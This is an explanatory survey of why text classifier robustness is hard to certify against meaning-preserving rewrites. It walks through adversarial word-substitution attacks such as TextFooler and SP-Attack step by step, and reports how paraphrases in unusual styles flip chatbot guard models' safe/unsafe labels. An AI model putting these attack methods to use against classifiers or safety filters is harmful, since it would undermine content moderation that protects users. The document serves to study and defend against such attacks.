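# Why the robustness of text classifiers is hard to certify against rewrites that keep the meaning

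## What a robustness certificate for a text classifier promises

A text classifier assigns a text one label from a fixed list. It can mark film reviews as positive or negative, separate spam from ordinary messages, or sort news articles by topic. A classifier that scores well on ordinary text may still change its label when someone rewords a sentence without changing its meaning. *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* (Morris, Lifland and colleagues, 2020) gives an example in which a classifier built on BERT, a widely used language model, marked "Skip the film and buy the philip glass soundtrack cd" as negative, but marked it as positive when "film" was changed to "films".

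An altered input like this one is called an adversarial example. It keeps its true label, the one competent readers would give it, but the model outputs a different label. Much of the research on this problem grew out of work on images. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013), Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues found that a "hardly perceptible" change could make a network misclassify an image, and that the same change could fool a second network trained on different data. An early remedy was to train on the altered images. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014), Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy did this with a classifier of handwritten digits, and its error rate on altered digits fell from 89.4% to 17.9%.

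Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, put this adversarial training into a general form. Carried over to text, it starts from a perturbation set B(x), the altered versions of a training text x that the method will consider. Training then looks for model parameters θ that solve

min over θ of the average, over training pairs (x, y), of [ max over x′ in B(x) of L(θ, x′, y) ]

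where y is the true label and L is the loss, a number that grows as the model's output moves away from y. The inner maximum is the worst altered version of x, and the outer minimum is the model that copes best with those worst versions. If training could compute the inner maximum exactly, a small enough value would prove that no text in B(x) fools the model. In practice an attack algorithm estimates it. Mądry and colleagues restarted their attack from 100,000 random points around single images and kept getting similar values, which is encouraging, but they acknowledge that isolated worse cases could still exist.

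### Surviving attacks and holding a certificate

A model can withstand every attack its makers have tried and still be vulnerable to a new one. In a preliminary experiment reported in *Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples*, Alzantot, Sharma and colleagues (2018) generated 1,000 adversarial film reviews, added them to the training data and retrained the classifier from scratch. The new model classified nearly all of the added reviews correctly but was no more resistant to new adversarial reviews.

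Defences for image classifiers have had the same trouble for longer. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) examined nine defences from one leading conference whose developers had claimed strong robustness without proving it. Seven seemed robust because existing attacks could not use their gradients, the slopes an attack follows towards a harmful change. Athalye and colleagues designed attacks to get around this obstacle, and broke six of the seven completely and the other partially. They point out that a defender has to show that no attack can succeed, while an attacker needs only one success.

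A text classifier can be right on far more sentences under a particular attack than under every permitted change. In *Achieving Verified Robustness to Symbol Substitutions via Interval Bound Propagation*, Huang, Stanforth and colleagues (2019) trained a sentiment classifier adversarially against up to three keyboard typos per sentence. It classified 74.9% of test sentences correctly under the attack used in training, but only 25.8% correctly under every permitted combination of typos. Even a short sentence such as "you've seen them a million times" has 2,951 permitted variants, and in one of their examples the attack missed the variant with "sern" for "seen", which changed the answer from negative to positive. The gap was much smaller for synonym replacements, 76.8% against 74.6%, where the attack had fewer variants to miss. No test sentence had more than 5,136 variants with synonyms, whereas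 the largest count with typos was about 1.4 million.

A certificate is a proof that the model's output is constant over the perturbation set. Trying every variant can prove this, but only when the set is small. In *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions*, Jia, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019) allowed each word of a film review to change to one of a few similar words, which gave the median review 10³¹ variants. Certification methods therefore have to cover the set without testing every variant, for example by bounding what the network can output or by taking a vote among its outputs on randomly altered copies of the text.

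### The formal statement

Write f(x) for the label that the model outputs on text x. A certificate for x over the perturbation set B(x) is the guarantee that

f(x′) = f(x) for every x′ in B(x).

What a certificate promises depends on B(x), which researchers have defined in several ways. Jia and colleagues give each word a list of permitted replacements, including the word itself, and B(x) contains every text that can be made by choosing one word from each list. *CluCERT* (2025) uses Hamming distance, the number of word pieces (the units that the model reads) that differ between two texts of equal length. *AdaptDel* (2025) uses edit distance, the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turn one text into the other. Other methods use embeddings, the vectors that represent words or sentences inside a model, and define B(x) as a region around the vector of x. When B(x)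 is defined by a distance, the certified radius is the largest distance at which the guarantee holds.

Some certificates are ordinary proofs, while others are statistical. For example, the method in *AdaptDel* draws random samples and returns a radius that is valid with probability 1 − α, for an α the user chooses in advance. *NLP Verification* (Casadio, Dinkar and colleagues, 2024) puts the usual error rate of such methods at 0.01%.

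A certificate guarantees that the model's label for one particular text stays the same across a stated perturbation set, even if that label is wrong. A model that marks every review positive therefore has a certificate for every text over any perturbation set. *Proof-Carrying Certificates for LLM Pipelines* (2026) makes the same point about embeddings, noting that an encoder that maps all texts to a single vector is perfectly stable and useless. The standard score, certified accuracy, partly guards against this by measuring the share of test texts that the model both classifies correctly and has a certificate for over a stated perturbation set. The always-positive model would still get 50% on a test set with equal numbers of good and bad reviews, however large the perturbation set, so a certified accuracy means little unless the perturbation set and the mix of labels are reported with it.

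A missing certificate does not show that the model is vulnerable. Most methods prove something about a larger, simpler set that contains B(x), and the proof can fail because of texts outside B(x), or even vectors that correspond to no text. The true share of robustly classified texts therefore lies between certified accuracy and accuracy under attack. For one network that Jia and colleagues trained with certification in mind, these figures were 74.2% and 75.0%, which places the true share within one percentage point. For a network of the same type trained on randomly chosen word substitutions, they were 0.3% and 35.2%, so the true share could be anywhere in that much wider range.

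### The texts a user cares about

A user of the classifier wants its answer to stay the same when somebody says the same thing in other words, and seldom has a list of substitutions in mind. Let M(x) be the set of all texts that readers take to mean the same as x. Casadio and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that must, under proposed laws, disclose that it is not human when a user asks. People can ask "Are you a Robot?", "Am I speaking with a person?" or the same question in many other ways, and the classifier has to recognise all of them.

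Attackers often have this kind of freedom too. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, 2018) distinguishes attackers who must leave an input indistinguishable from the original from those who need only preserve its content. Its example of the second kind is someone who streams a pirated boxing match. Viewers will tolerate obvious cropping or an added border as long as they can enjoy the fight, so a detector that resists only invisible changes does not stop the pirate.

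No one can write M(x) down, and a certificate needs a set with a mathematical description. So B(x) stands in for M(x), and the two can differ in two ways:

- B(x) leaves out rewrites that belong to M(x). The certificate is silent about them, and the model may get them wrong.
- B(x) lets in texts whose true label differs from that of x. The certificate covers them, and the model is certain to get them wrong if it was right about x.

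Take the review "The film is good", the paraphrase "I enjoyed this movie" and the opposite "The film is bad". All three have four words. The opposite differs from the original in one word, so its Hamming distance is 1. The paraphrase shares no word with the original, so its distance is 4. A certificate of radius 1 over a vocabulary of 50,000 words covers 199,997 texts, among them "The film is bad", and does not reach "I enjoyed this movie". Raising the radius to 4 brings the paraphrase in, along with every other text of four words, all of which must then get the same label. No radius admits the paraphrase and keeps the opposite out. (Tramèr and colleagues, whose work on images comes up below, showed that the same bind arises whenever distance and true label are out of step.)

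Synonym lists are better at excluding texts with the opposite meaning. Suppose the original text is "The film is good", and the lists allow "film" to become "movie" and "good" to become "great" or "fine". The set then holds six texts, all positive, and excludes "The film is bad". But it also excludes "I enjoyed this movie", which has a similar meaning, because no synonym list turns "The" into "I" or "is" into "this".

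Coverage is the share of a text's meaning-preserving rewrites that lie inside the certified perturbation set. It measures how many of these rewrites the set omits, but not how many texts with a different meaning it includes. The radius-4 set, for example, covers every four-word paraphrase but has the drawback just described. Coverage is hard to measure because there is no complete list of M(x) from which to calculate a share. The closest published measure is probably what Casadio and colleagues call generalisability. They use programs to generate rewrites and measure what share of the rewrites' embeddings fall inside the regions they have verified. The result depends on who or what wrote the rewrites, and a generator that mostly swaps synonyms will overstate the coverage of a certificate built on synonym lists.

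### Changes of meaning and changes of label

A meaning-preserving rewrite says the same thing as the original, while a label-preserving rewrite only needs to have the same true label. "The food is good" and "The film is good" differ in meaning, but both are positive, so a certificate can cover both without harm. A certificate does harm only when it covers texts whose true label differs from that of x, so these are the intruders in B(x). The omissions are rewrites that keep the meaning of x but fall outside B(x). Readers would assign no label to nonsense such as "The film is seventeen", so a classifier can give it the same label as x without losing accuracy.

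A rewrite that keeps the meaning usually also keeps the true label, but that depends on the task. Morris and colleagues imagine a classifier that sorts passages into Modern and Early Modern English. Changing "why" to "wherefore" keeps the meaning of a passage but may change its correct label.

Then there is the phrase "the rewrite changed the label", which can refer to the model's label or to the true one. Chen, Ji and Evans (2022), in *Balanced Adversarial Training*, keep the two apart by writing O(x) for the true label beside f(x) for the model's, and they name the two resulting errors "fickle" and "obstinate". Starting from "The film is good", correctly marked positive, the possibilities are these:

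| Rewrite | Model's label stays positive | Model's label turns negative |
|---|---|---|
| "I enjoyed this movie" (true label stays positive) | Correct | Fickle error: an adversarial example in the usual sense |
| "The film is bad" (true label turns negative) | Obstinate error | Correct |

A certificate rules out the outcomes in the right-hand column for every text in B(x). This prevents errors in the upper row but also excludes the correct answer in the lower row.

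### Why images were easier

For images, limiting a simple distance from the original kept true labels fixed fairly well. A common limit lets every pixel change by at most a small amount ε. Goodfellow and colleagues justified this by the precision of the data. Many image files store 8 bits per pixel and discard anything finer than 1/255 of the range from dark to bright, so a classifier should not react to smaller differences. A picture of a panda still shows a panda after such a change. The space of images is also continuous, and as Casadio and colleagues note, every point in it corresponds to a valid image, so a region around an image contains only valid images.

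Even for images, a certificate only assumes that the true label stays constant, as *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans* (2018) makes explicit. This assumption can fail when ε is large. In *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) tested a digit classifier with a certified accuracy of 87% for pixel changes of up to 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1. They altered digits by hand within that limit so that people read them as different digits. The model agreed with the people on 12% of these images, about what guessing would achieve. Even robustness to small pixel changes remains largely unsolved, according to Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) in *Position*, who call it a necessary but not sufficient test.

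Text is discrete, so even the smallest change alters a whole character or word, and a reader can see it. The number of altered words also doesn't measure how much the meaning has changed, since a single word can reverse it. Small shifts in meaning can also add up over a chain of similar words. Jia and colleagues considered treating all similar words as identical, so that swapping one for another could not change a model's prediction. They linked each word to at most eight close neighbours in a vector space designed to keep opposites apart, then grouped all words connected by a chain of links. Of 50,000 words, 19,122 ended up in a single group, including "good", "bad", "excellent" and "terrible".

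## Word substitutions that change a classifier's answer, and whether readers accept them

Most published attacks on text classifiers swap individual words for others of similar meaning. Jin, Jin and colleagues (2019), in *Is BERT Really Robust?*, introduced one of the best known, TextFooler. It needs no knowledge of the classifier's inner workings, only the label and the confidence scores that come back when it submits a text. Starting from a correctly classified text, it works like this:

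1. **Rank the words.** TextFooler deletes each word in turn and records how far the classifier's confidence in the correct label falls. If the deletion alone changes the label, the word's score also includes the rise in confidence in the new label. Function words such as "the" and "when" drop out of the ranking.
2. **Propose replacements.** For the highest-ranked word, it looks up the 50 nearest neighbours in a vector space that keeps opposites apart. It measures nearness by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point the same way. Jin and colleagues give 0.7 as the minimum, although Morris and colleagues report 0.5 for the same attack.
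3. **Filter them.** A replacement must be the same part of speech as the original word. TextFooler then puts it into the sentence and turns the whole sentence into a vector with a separate model, the Universal Sentence Encoder. The replacement survives only if the sentence's cosine similarity stays above a second threshold.
4. **Test the survivors.** If any of them changes the label, TextFooler returns the one that leaves the sentence most similar to the original, and stops. Otherwise it keeps the replacement that lowers the classifier's confidence most and moves on to the next word.

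One of the film reviews TextFooler attacked reads "The characters, cast in impossibly contrived situations, are totally estranged from reality". TextFooler replaced "contrived situations" with "engineered circumstances" and "totally" with "fully", and the classifier changed its answer.

Against a BERT classifier of short film reviews, the attack cut accuracy from 86.0% to 11.5%. It changed 16.7% of the words, or about three in a typical 20-word review, and submitted an average of 166 texts per review to the classifier. On longer reviews, accuracy fell from 90.9% to 13.6%, with only 6.1% of the words changed. The ranking step accounted for much of the drop on short reviews. When Jin and colleagues changed the same share of words but picked them at random, accuracy fell only to 68.3%. These results are for 2019 classifiers built on a BERT with 110 million parameters, and can't be used to predict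 how often the attack would succeed against a current model.

Jin and colleagues also had two native English speakers judge 100 altered film reviews. The judges gave the original and altered versions the same label 92% of the time. They also rated each altered review as similar in meaning to the original (1), ambiguous (0.5) or dissimilar (0), and the average was 0.91. By these figures, TextFooler had found thousands of real errors, but its developers acknowledged some bad substitutions, such as "testify" for "shows" in a sentence about a man who shows someone the ransom money.

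### Later raters disagreed

Morris and colleagues suspected that the earlier ratings were inflated because the questions asked about "similarity". Two sentences that share nearly all their words look similar, even if the one word that differs reverses the meaning. The researchers showed crowd workers the original and altered passages side by side with the differences highlighted, and asked them to rate whether the changes "preserve the original meaning", from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). Ten workers rated each text, with 100 texts for each combination of attack and data set. TextFooler averaged 3.28, close to "not sure". In one case it changed the classifier's answer by turning "a riveting and surprisingly romantic ride" into "a baffling and surprisingly sappy motorbike". The attack that Alzantot and colleagues published a year before TextFooler averaged 2.70.

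Morris and colleagues then looked for thresholds that would exclude such texts. They asked workers whether swapping one word for another generally preserves a sentence's meaning, and raised the minimum word similarity to 0.9 based on the answers. Keeping that minimum, they generated texts at five sentence-similarity thresholds between 0.95 and 0.99 and had workers rate them. They chose 0.98, where workers on average agreed that the meaning was intact. This threshold is not directly comparable to TextFooler's because they used a different sentence encoder. They also added a grammar checker.

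With the stricter rules, the average rating on short film reviews rose from 3.37 to 4.18, and the attack's success rate fell from 86.6% to 10.6%. On Yelp reviews of restaurants and other services, the success rate fell from 93.2% to 5.3%. The word threshold made the most difference. When Morris and colleagues removed only that threshold, the success rate on film reviews rose to 52.9%. Removing only the sentence threshold raised it to 28.7%, and removing only the grammar checker raised it to 11.6%.

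The share of reviews on which the classifier was vulnerable is probably higher than 10.6%, because a strict threshold rejects good substitutions along with bad ones, and the attack tries only a small part of what the threshold permits. But most readers would accept the failures it did find as failures. The earlier example of "film" and "films" came from this stricter attack.

Hauser, Meng and colleagues (2021), in *BERT is Robust! A Case Against Synonym-Based Adversarial Examples in Text Classification*, studied individual word substitutions instead of whole texts. The substitutions came from four attacks on BERT: TextFooler; PWWS, which takes synonyms from the dictionary-like database WordNet; and BERT-Attack and BAE, which use BERT itself to suggest words that fit the gap. Workers rated whether each change preserved the meaning on a scale from 1 to 7. For each attack, they rated 100 word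 pairs alone and another 100 in an 11-word excerpt. In context, TextFooler averaged 3.47, PWWS 2.70, BERT-Attack 2.55 and BAE 1.85, all below the neutral score of 4.

PWWS had scored 3.83 when workers saw the words alone, almost the same as TextFooler. Its lower score when workers saw the words in context suggests that many WordNet synonyms matched the wrong sense of the word. Any synonym list compiled without considering the sentence may have the same problem, whether it is used in an attack or to build a perturbation set for a certificate.

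BAE had the lowest scores, although it required a higher sentence similarity than the others. A word can fit a sentence and still change its meaning, and the similarity score from a sentence encoder may hardly drop.

From these ratings Hauser and colleagues estimated how many complete attacks were valid, counting an attack as valid only if every substitution in it was. Let q be the share of single substitutions that workers accepted with an average score of at least 5 ("somewhat agree"), and p(i) the share of successful attacks that changed i words. Then

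P(valid attack) ≈ sum over i of p(i) · qⁱ

For TextFooler, q was 0.24, so an attack that changed one word had a 24% chance of being valid, one that changed two had about 6%, and one that changed three had just over 1%. Overall, the paper estimated that about 4% of TextFooler's successful attacks and 1% of BAE's were valid. This is the source of its headline figure, that between 96% and 99% of successful attacks did not preserve the meaning.

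Nobody rated the complete texts, though, and the calculation treats the substitutions in a text as independent. A change of meaning in one 11-word fragment may also barely affect the meaning of a whole review. Hauser and colleagues argue that their estimate is, if anything, too favorable to the attacks, because readers are less likely to accept several changes together than each one alone. That is plausible, but the 96% is still calculated from a few hundred ratings by crowd workers, who can be careless. In a first trial, many agreed that replacing "good" with "bad" preserves the meaning, so Hauser and colleagues rewrote the instructions.

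Hauser and colleagues also found a flaw in how TextFooler applies its sentence threshold. After each substitution, it compares the new sentence with the previous altered version instead of the original, so small losses in similarity can add up without triggering the filter. When they kept the same thresholds but always compared with the original, TextFooler's success rate fell from 85.0% to 25.0% on news articles and from 90.5% to 49.2% on Yelp reviews.

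The largest study of readers, *How do humans perceive adversarial text?* (Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy, 2023), surveyed 378 people on texts altered by nine word-level attacks on sentiment classifiers. Each participant first saw five altered and five untouched texts, one at a time and in random order, and marked each as positive or negative. Participants gave the right label to 71.86% of the altered texts and 88.78% of the untouched ones. Later they saw four other altered texts next to their originals and rated whether the meaning was preserved, on a scale of "no" (1), "somehow" (2), "almost" (3) and "yes" (4). The average rating was 2.11.

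The second percentage is a baseline, showing that readers "mislabel" more than a tenth of unaltered reviews. The attacks raised that rate by about 17 percentage points. Dyrmishi and colleagues may have lowered the meaning ratings by sampling evenly from lightly and heavily altered texts, with up to 40% of the words changed, since they found that these ratings fell as the number of changes rose. An attack that usually succeeds with one or two changes would look worse in such a sample than in normal use.

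For *TCAB*, a benchmark of 1.5 million successful attacks, Asthana, Xie and colleagues (2022) asked workers only about labels. The attacks came from twelve methods, some of which misspell words instead of replacing them. Five workers rated each of 5,581 altered texts on a five-point scale, judging sentiment from strongly negative to strongly positive and abusive comments by how toxic they were. The original label still held for 67.6% of the texts overall, with about 81% for abusive comments but only about 50% for sentiment.

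### Why labels survive more often than meanings

All of these studies include TextFooler, so its results can be compared across them. The third column below converts each meaning score to a scale from 0 (the lowest possible rating) to 1 (the highest). The comparison is rough because the original scales are worded differently.

| Study | Meaning preserved (original scale) | Converted to 0–1 | Label preserved |
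|---|---|---|---|
| Jin and colleagues | 0.91 (0 to 1) | 0.91 | 92% |
| Morris and colleagues | 3.28 (1 to 5) | 0.57 | not measured |
| Hauser and colleagues, single substitutions | 3.47 (1 to 7) | 0.41 | not measured |
| Dyrmishi and colleagues | 2.47 (1 to 4) | 0.49 | 85.9% |
| Asthana and colleagues, film reviews | not measured | not measured | 41% and 43% on two data sets |

Dyrmishi and colleagues asked the same participants to label texts and to judge whether their meaning had been preserved, and TextFooler did far better on labels than on meaning. Participants chose the right label for 85.9% of its texts, which was not significantly different from the result for unchanged texts. This is partly because a sentiment label records very little of what a text says. Morris and colleagues show a review in which TextFooler changed "some clever bits" to "some clever smithereens". The phrase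 no longer makes sense, but the review still ends by calling the film "only partly satisfying", so a reader can tell that the critic was lukewarm. Readers can often infer the label from the remaining words even when the substitutions have damaged the meaning. Consistent with this, Dyrmishi and colleagues found that changing more words lowered the meaning ratings but had no measurable effect on how often readers chose the right label.

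Abusive comments have even more of this redundancy. In one TCAB example, an attack changed "moron" to "moon", but the rest of the comment still insulted its reader. That may be why the original label still applied much more often for abuse than for sentiment.

Results also depend on which answers readers can choose from. A reader choosing between positive and negative will be right half the time by guessing, even if the text is gibberish. For BAE and another attack, CLARE, participants chose the right label for 55.4% of the texts, barely above chance, and rated the meaning at 1.7 out of 4. Asthana and colleagues used a scale with a neutral midpoint, and counted a positive or negative text as having lost its label if the middle rating of the five workers was neutral. This probably accounts for much of the gap between their 41% to 43% for TextFooler and the 85.9% that Dyrmishi and colleagues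 found. One of the two film-review data sets that Asthana and colleagues used also consists largely of short phrases, which are easy to read as neutral. Their workers rated only altered texts, so we can't tell how many of the originals they would also have rated neutral.

Whether an attack must preserve the text's meaning or only its true label depends on what the attack is supposed to show. The classifier made an error when it marked the "smithereens" review as positive, because the true label was still negative, even if the altered text is a very poor paraphrase. Other reported failures are not errors. TextFooler changed the description of a film from "always watchable yet hardly memorable" to "always watchable yet just memorable", and another attack replaced "amateurish" with "enthusiastic" in "the acting is amateurish". The classifier was right to switch to positive in the second case,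 but the switch counts as a successful attack in the benchmark.

Hauser and colleagues estimate that at least 96% of the attacks changed the meaning, which makes these attacks poor evidence about paraphrases, although BERT's answers to the altered texts may still have been wrong. How much the remaining errors matter depends on whether anyone would write such texts. Participants in Dyrmishi and colleagues' study suspected that a computer had altered 60% of the attacked texts, compared with 21% of the originals, so a spammer whose message has to convince a human reader would gain little from many of these attacks.

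### Failures from a single word

An attack that changes only one word should spoil a text less than one that changes several. In *Single Word Change is All You Need* (2024; published in *Expert Systems* in July 2025), Xu, Alnegheimish and colleagues found that many existing attacks already succeeded by changing one word. On short film reviews, this was true of 49% of TextFooler's successes and 66% of CLARE's. The same words also recurred across attacks. For example, adding "online" to business news repeatedly made a classifier label it as technology.

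To study this, Xu and colleagues define two measures. The first, κ(w), describes the power of a word w:

κ(w) = the share of correctly classified texts whose label changes when w replaces some word in the text

The attacker may put w in any position, and only one position has to work. The second, ρ, measures the classifier's robustness and equals 1 minus the average of κ(w) over the vocabulary. If a vocabulary had three words with κ values of 0.5, 0.1 and 0, the average would be 0.2 and ρ would be 0.8.

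For a BERT classifier with a vocabulary of about 30,000 words, Xu and colleagues calculated κ exactly by trying every word in every position, which took 115 hours on one graphics processor for film reviews and 197 hours for news. On film reviews, 95% of words could each change the label of at least 12.4% of the texts. The most powerful 0.1%, or about 30 words, could each change up to 49.4%. (MIT's article *A new way to test how well AI systems classify text* (2025) attributes almost half of all label changes to these words, which is a different claim from the paper's.) The value of ρ was 83.8% for film reviews and 90.9% for news.

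A cheaper method estimates the effect of a substitution from the classifier's gradients. It hides the word at position k behind a mask, giving a masked text s, and calculates the gradient g of the log-probability of the correct label y with respect to the mask's embedding. For every word w in the vocabulary, it then uses the approximation

log P(y | s with w in place of the mask) ≈ log P(y | s) + g · (e_w − e_mask)

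where e_w and e_mask are the embeddings of w and of the mask. One gradient serves for all 30,000 words at that position. The method tests the most promising substitutions on the real classifier and gives up after a set number of failures in a row. Because it can miss some label changes, it yields a lower bound on κ and an upper bound on ρ.

Neither measure accounts for meaning. A label change caused by swapping "good" for "bad" lowers ρ just as one caused by a harmless substitution does, so even a perfect classifier would have a ρ below 100%. ρ is also different from certified accuracy, although both are percentages. If one of the 30,000 words can change a text's label and the other 29,999 cannot, the text contributes almost the full amount to ρ but has no certificate for single-word substitutions.

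The attack itself, SP-Attack, takes meaning into account. It tries the 50 words with the highest κ in every position of a text and collects up to 50 versions that change the label. It then picks the version with the best combined score for similarity to the original, measured with the Universal Sentence Encoder, and fluency, measured with BERT. The attack counts as successful only if the similarity is above 0.8. It succeeded on 93.5% of correctly classified film reviews and 82.7% of news articles. MIT's article describes a somewhat different check, in which a second large language model compares the meanings of the two sentences. Both checks use a model instead of a human reader, and Xu and colleagues acknowledge that typically only a human can verify that an altered text is legitimate.

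They also asked human raters, who found that SP-Attack preserved the original label in 93% of film reviews and 87% of news articles, compared with 69% and 80% for TextFooler. For similarity, the raters gave SP-Attack 4.02 out of 5 on film reviews and 3.47 on news, slightly higher than TextFooler on both. The warning from Morris and colleagues applies to these scores because the raters were asked about similarity.

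If the rated texts were typical, multiplying the two percentages suggests that changing one word could fool the classifier without changing the true label in about 87% of film reviews and 72% of news texts. Morris and colleagues were left with 10.6%, partly because they required the meaning to survive and used a much stricter filter. SP-Attack also benefits from using the classifier's gradients to find powerful words beforehand. The true rate of meaning-preserving failures for such classifiers probably lies between the two studies' results, but neither study shows where. Xu and colleagues tested BERT and similarly small models and left large language models to future work.

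Their defence, SP-Defense, retrains the classifier on texts in which one word has been replaced. Some replacements are chosen at random, some by following the gradient towards a wrong answer, and some because they occur much more often in texts with a different label. Xu and colleagues report that across four data sets, retraining raised ρ by an average of 14.6 percentage points for BERT and 13.9 for DistilBERT, a smaller version of it, and lowered SP-Attack's success rate by 30.4 and 21.2 points. Accuracy on ordinary texts hardly changed.

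The results varied widely around the averages. For BERT on news, the attack's success rate fell from 82.7% to 33.7%, compared with 66.2% after training on random replacements alone. For BERT on film reviews, it fell only from 93.5% to 61.8%, and for DistilBERT on the same reviews it did not fall.

For BERT on film reviews, ρ rose to 99.8% on a sample of the training texts. This may be too high, because it means that on average only about 60 words in a vocabulary of 30,000 can change a review's label. Even in a sentence as short as "The film is good", more than 60 words could replace "good" and rightly make the review negative. On test reviews ρ was 83.1%, so the classifier was far less rigid on texts it had not seen, and a single well-chosen word could still fool it on most of them.

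## Whole-sentence rewrites and paraphrases written by language models

Synonym swaps replace words one for one, so the number of words and their order stay the same. When people reword a text, they usually make broader changes, such as turning a passive sentence into an active one, merging two sentences, leaving out a detail or adopting a more formal tone.

Xu, Ramirez and Veeramachaneni (2020), in *Rewriting Meaningful Sentences via Conditional BERT Sampling*, describe a classifier that correctly filed the headline "Turkey is put on track for EU membership" under world news, but filed the rewrite "EU puts Turkey on track for full membership" under business. Both headlines have eight words, and they differ in four places: "EU" replaces "Turkey", "puts" replaces "is", "Turkey" replaces "put" and "full" replaces "EU". No sensible synonym list would allow these changes, and a limit of four changed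 words would also allow "Turkey is put on sale for Christmas dinner", which is business news.

The rewritten headline also adds a small detail missing from the original, which is who put Turkey on track. A paraphrase can change what a text states or implies even when no single word is wrong. Casadio and colleagues found several cases when they asked Vicuna, an early open chatbot, to rephrase medical questions. "Hair loss!" became "Baldness is upon thee!", and "Where did my period go??" became "I seem to have misplaced my period", as if the writer had lost an object. When someone asked why skipping meals gave them headaches, Vicuna's rewrite attributed the headaches to low blood sugar, a diagnosis the question did not contain.

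Earlier paraphrase generators had less freedom. Around 2018, some took a grammatical template along with the sentence and produced a version in that shape, while others applied fixed rules, such as contracting "what is" to "what's". Xu and colleagues instead had BERT rewrite a sentence one piece at a time. Their program hides a randomly chosen piece and draws a replacement z with probability proportional to

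p_BERT(z) · exp(−κ · max(0, σ − s(z)))

The first factor is high when z fits the surrounding words. In the second, s(z) is the cosine similarity between the original sentence and the new one, σ is the target similarity, and κ sets the penalty for falling below σ. After many draws, the sentence can have a different structure. For example, a name can appear in a new position and later disappear from its old one.

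With the same limits on similarity and fluency, this method fooled classifiers more often than TextFooler on all six data sets. But some rewrites that Xu and colleagues present as similar in meaning changed the facts. A football team's 34-to-31 win became a "21-to-22 victory", and a 15-month ban on live cattle exports to the United States became a 20-year ban on British beef. The football report was still about sport, so the classifier was wrong to call it world news. The cattle story had moved from business towards world news, so the classifier may have been right to change its label.

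### Ordinary paraphrases

Many paraphrases written by language models have little effect on classifiers' accuracy. Sourati, Deshpande and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Text Classification*, had GPT-3.5 paraphrase news articles, encyclopedia entries and film reviews. They tested three standard classifiers and three prototype networks, which classify a text by its distance from typical examples learned in training. No classifier lost more than 1.7 percentage points of accuracy on any data set, and a few scored slightly higher. On the film reviews, by contrast, more than 99% of TextFooler's attacks on the standard classifiers succeeded.

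Accuracy can hide changes that cancel out, however. Let a be the share of texts whose label goes from right to wrong after paraphrasing, b the share that go from wrong to right, and c the share that go from one wrong label to another. Then

accuracy drop = a − b
flip rate = a + b + c

*Evaluating LLM Robustness Under Domain-Specific Prompt Perturbations in Public Health Applications* (2026) reports that two small language models each changed their answers on about 19.5% of altered prompts, but their accuracy fell by only 6 and 8 points. *LLMs Show Surface-Form Brittleness Under Paraphrase Stress Tests* (2025) also reports changes both from right to wrong and from wrong to right, in two models with seven billion parameters that lost between 6 and 10 points of accuracy on paraphrased science questions. *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (2025) covers many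 more models, most of which also lost accuracy on paraphrased questions. Because changes in opposite directions offset each other in the accuracy figure, the classifiers that Sourati and colleagues tested may have changed their labels more often than the small drops in accuracy suggest.

How much a rewrite matters also depends on what the classifier measures. In *Account-history features for social bot detection* (Katyal, 2026), a classifier tried to detect bots by counting features such as links, hashtags and capital letters in accounts' tweets and profiles. Katyal edited the bots' tweets to make these counts more like those of human users. The classifier's AUC, the probability that it ranks a random bot above a random human, fell from 0.842 to 0.785. Katyal intended the edits as a cautious imitation of what a language model would do, but they followed fixed rules and left the wording almost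 untouched, so the result is weak evidence about paraphrases.

In *How Robust Is Multimodal Claim Verification to LLM Rewriting?*, Wu, Ho and colleagues (2026) asked 11 openly available language models whether a table or figure supported or refuted a claim from a scientific paper. Another language model had rewritten the claims in ways researchers commonly request, such as correcting the grammar, improving the flow or making the tone more cautious. Few of the models lost a significant amount of accuracy.

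Wu and colleagues measured each model's confidence by running it ten times per claim and counting how often it answered "support". When the evidence refuted the claim, a more cautious tone raised this share in all 11 models, by 2 to 9 percentage points. Most models gave the same answer in nearly all ten runs, so such a small shift seldom changed the verdict. It could change many more verdicts on claims where the model's answers are split.

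Some of this shift towards accepting claims may be correct, because "approximately 46.6%" is harder to refute than "46.6%". The shift persisted when Wu and colleagues removed rewrites with hedges before numbers and comparisons, but they acknowledge that a simple filter cannot catch every change of meaning.

Labels can be much less stable for some groups of texts than they are on average. In *Guarding the Meaning*, Pinneri and Louizos (2025) tested six guard models, which mark a chatbot's responses as safe or unsafe. They counted a response as flipped if at least one of its paraphrases received the other label. Fewer than 1% of responses flipped when a model had confidently marked the original safe, compared with 36% to 75% when it had confidently marked the original unsafe. The unsafe groups may have been small, since a handful of responses would produce figures such as 50%, 60% and 75%.

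The style of the paraphrase made a large difference even for responses that guard models had confidently marked safe. With ordinary paraphrases, the larger versions of LLaMA Guard and Granite Guardian changed their labels on 0.25% and 0.06% of these responses. When the paraphrases imitated Shakespeare, legal language, melodrama or pirate speech, the rates rose to 6.5% and 18.9%.

Pinneri and Louizos also trained the guard models to give all paraphrases of a response similar scores. This reduced flips on ordinary paraphrases. They report that the benefit extended to the new styles, but it did so only for responses confidently marked unsafe. For those marked safe, the flip rates in the new styles rose to 10.0% and 26.9%. When the training target was the average score of each set of paraphrases, flips became rare partly because the models marked more responses as safe, and accuracy fell.

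Pfründer, Loconte and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Attacks Reveal Divergent Deception Competence in Humans and Generative Language Models*, trained a recent relative of BERT to distinguish true personal stories from invented ones. Rewording a story does not change its correct label, which depends on whether the events happened. They sampled stories that the classifier had labelled correctly with at least 80% confidence and asked the language model Llama 3.3 to paraphrase them, without mentioning deception. Paraphrasing changed the classifier's label for 35.4% of the invented stories but only 0.8% of the true ones.

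Because the cases were selected for high confidence, some loss of confidence is likely whenever they are scored again, but that applies to both groups. A better explanation is that the language model's usual style resembles the style the classifier learned to associate with true stories. If the groups were equally large, the average flip rate would be about 18%, which would not represent either group.

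### Paraphrases chosen because they fool the model

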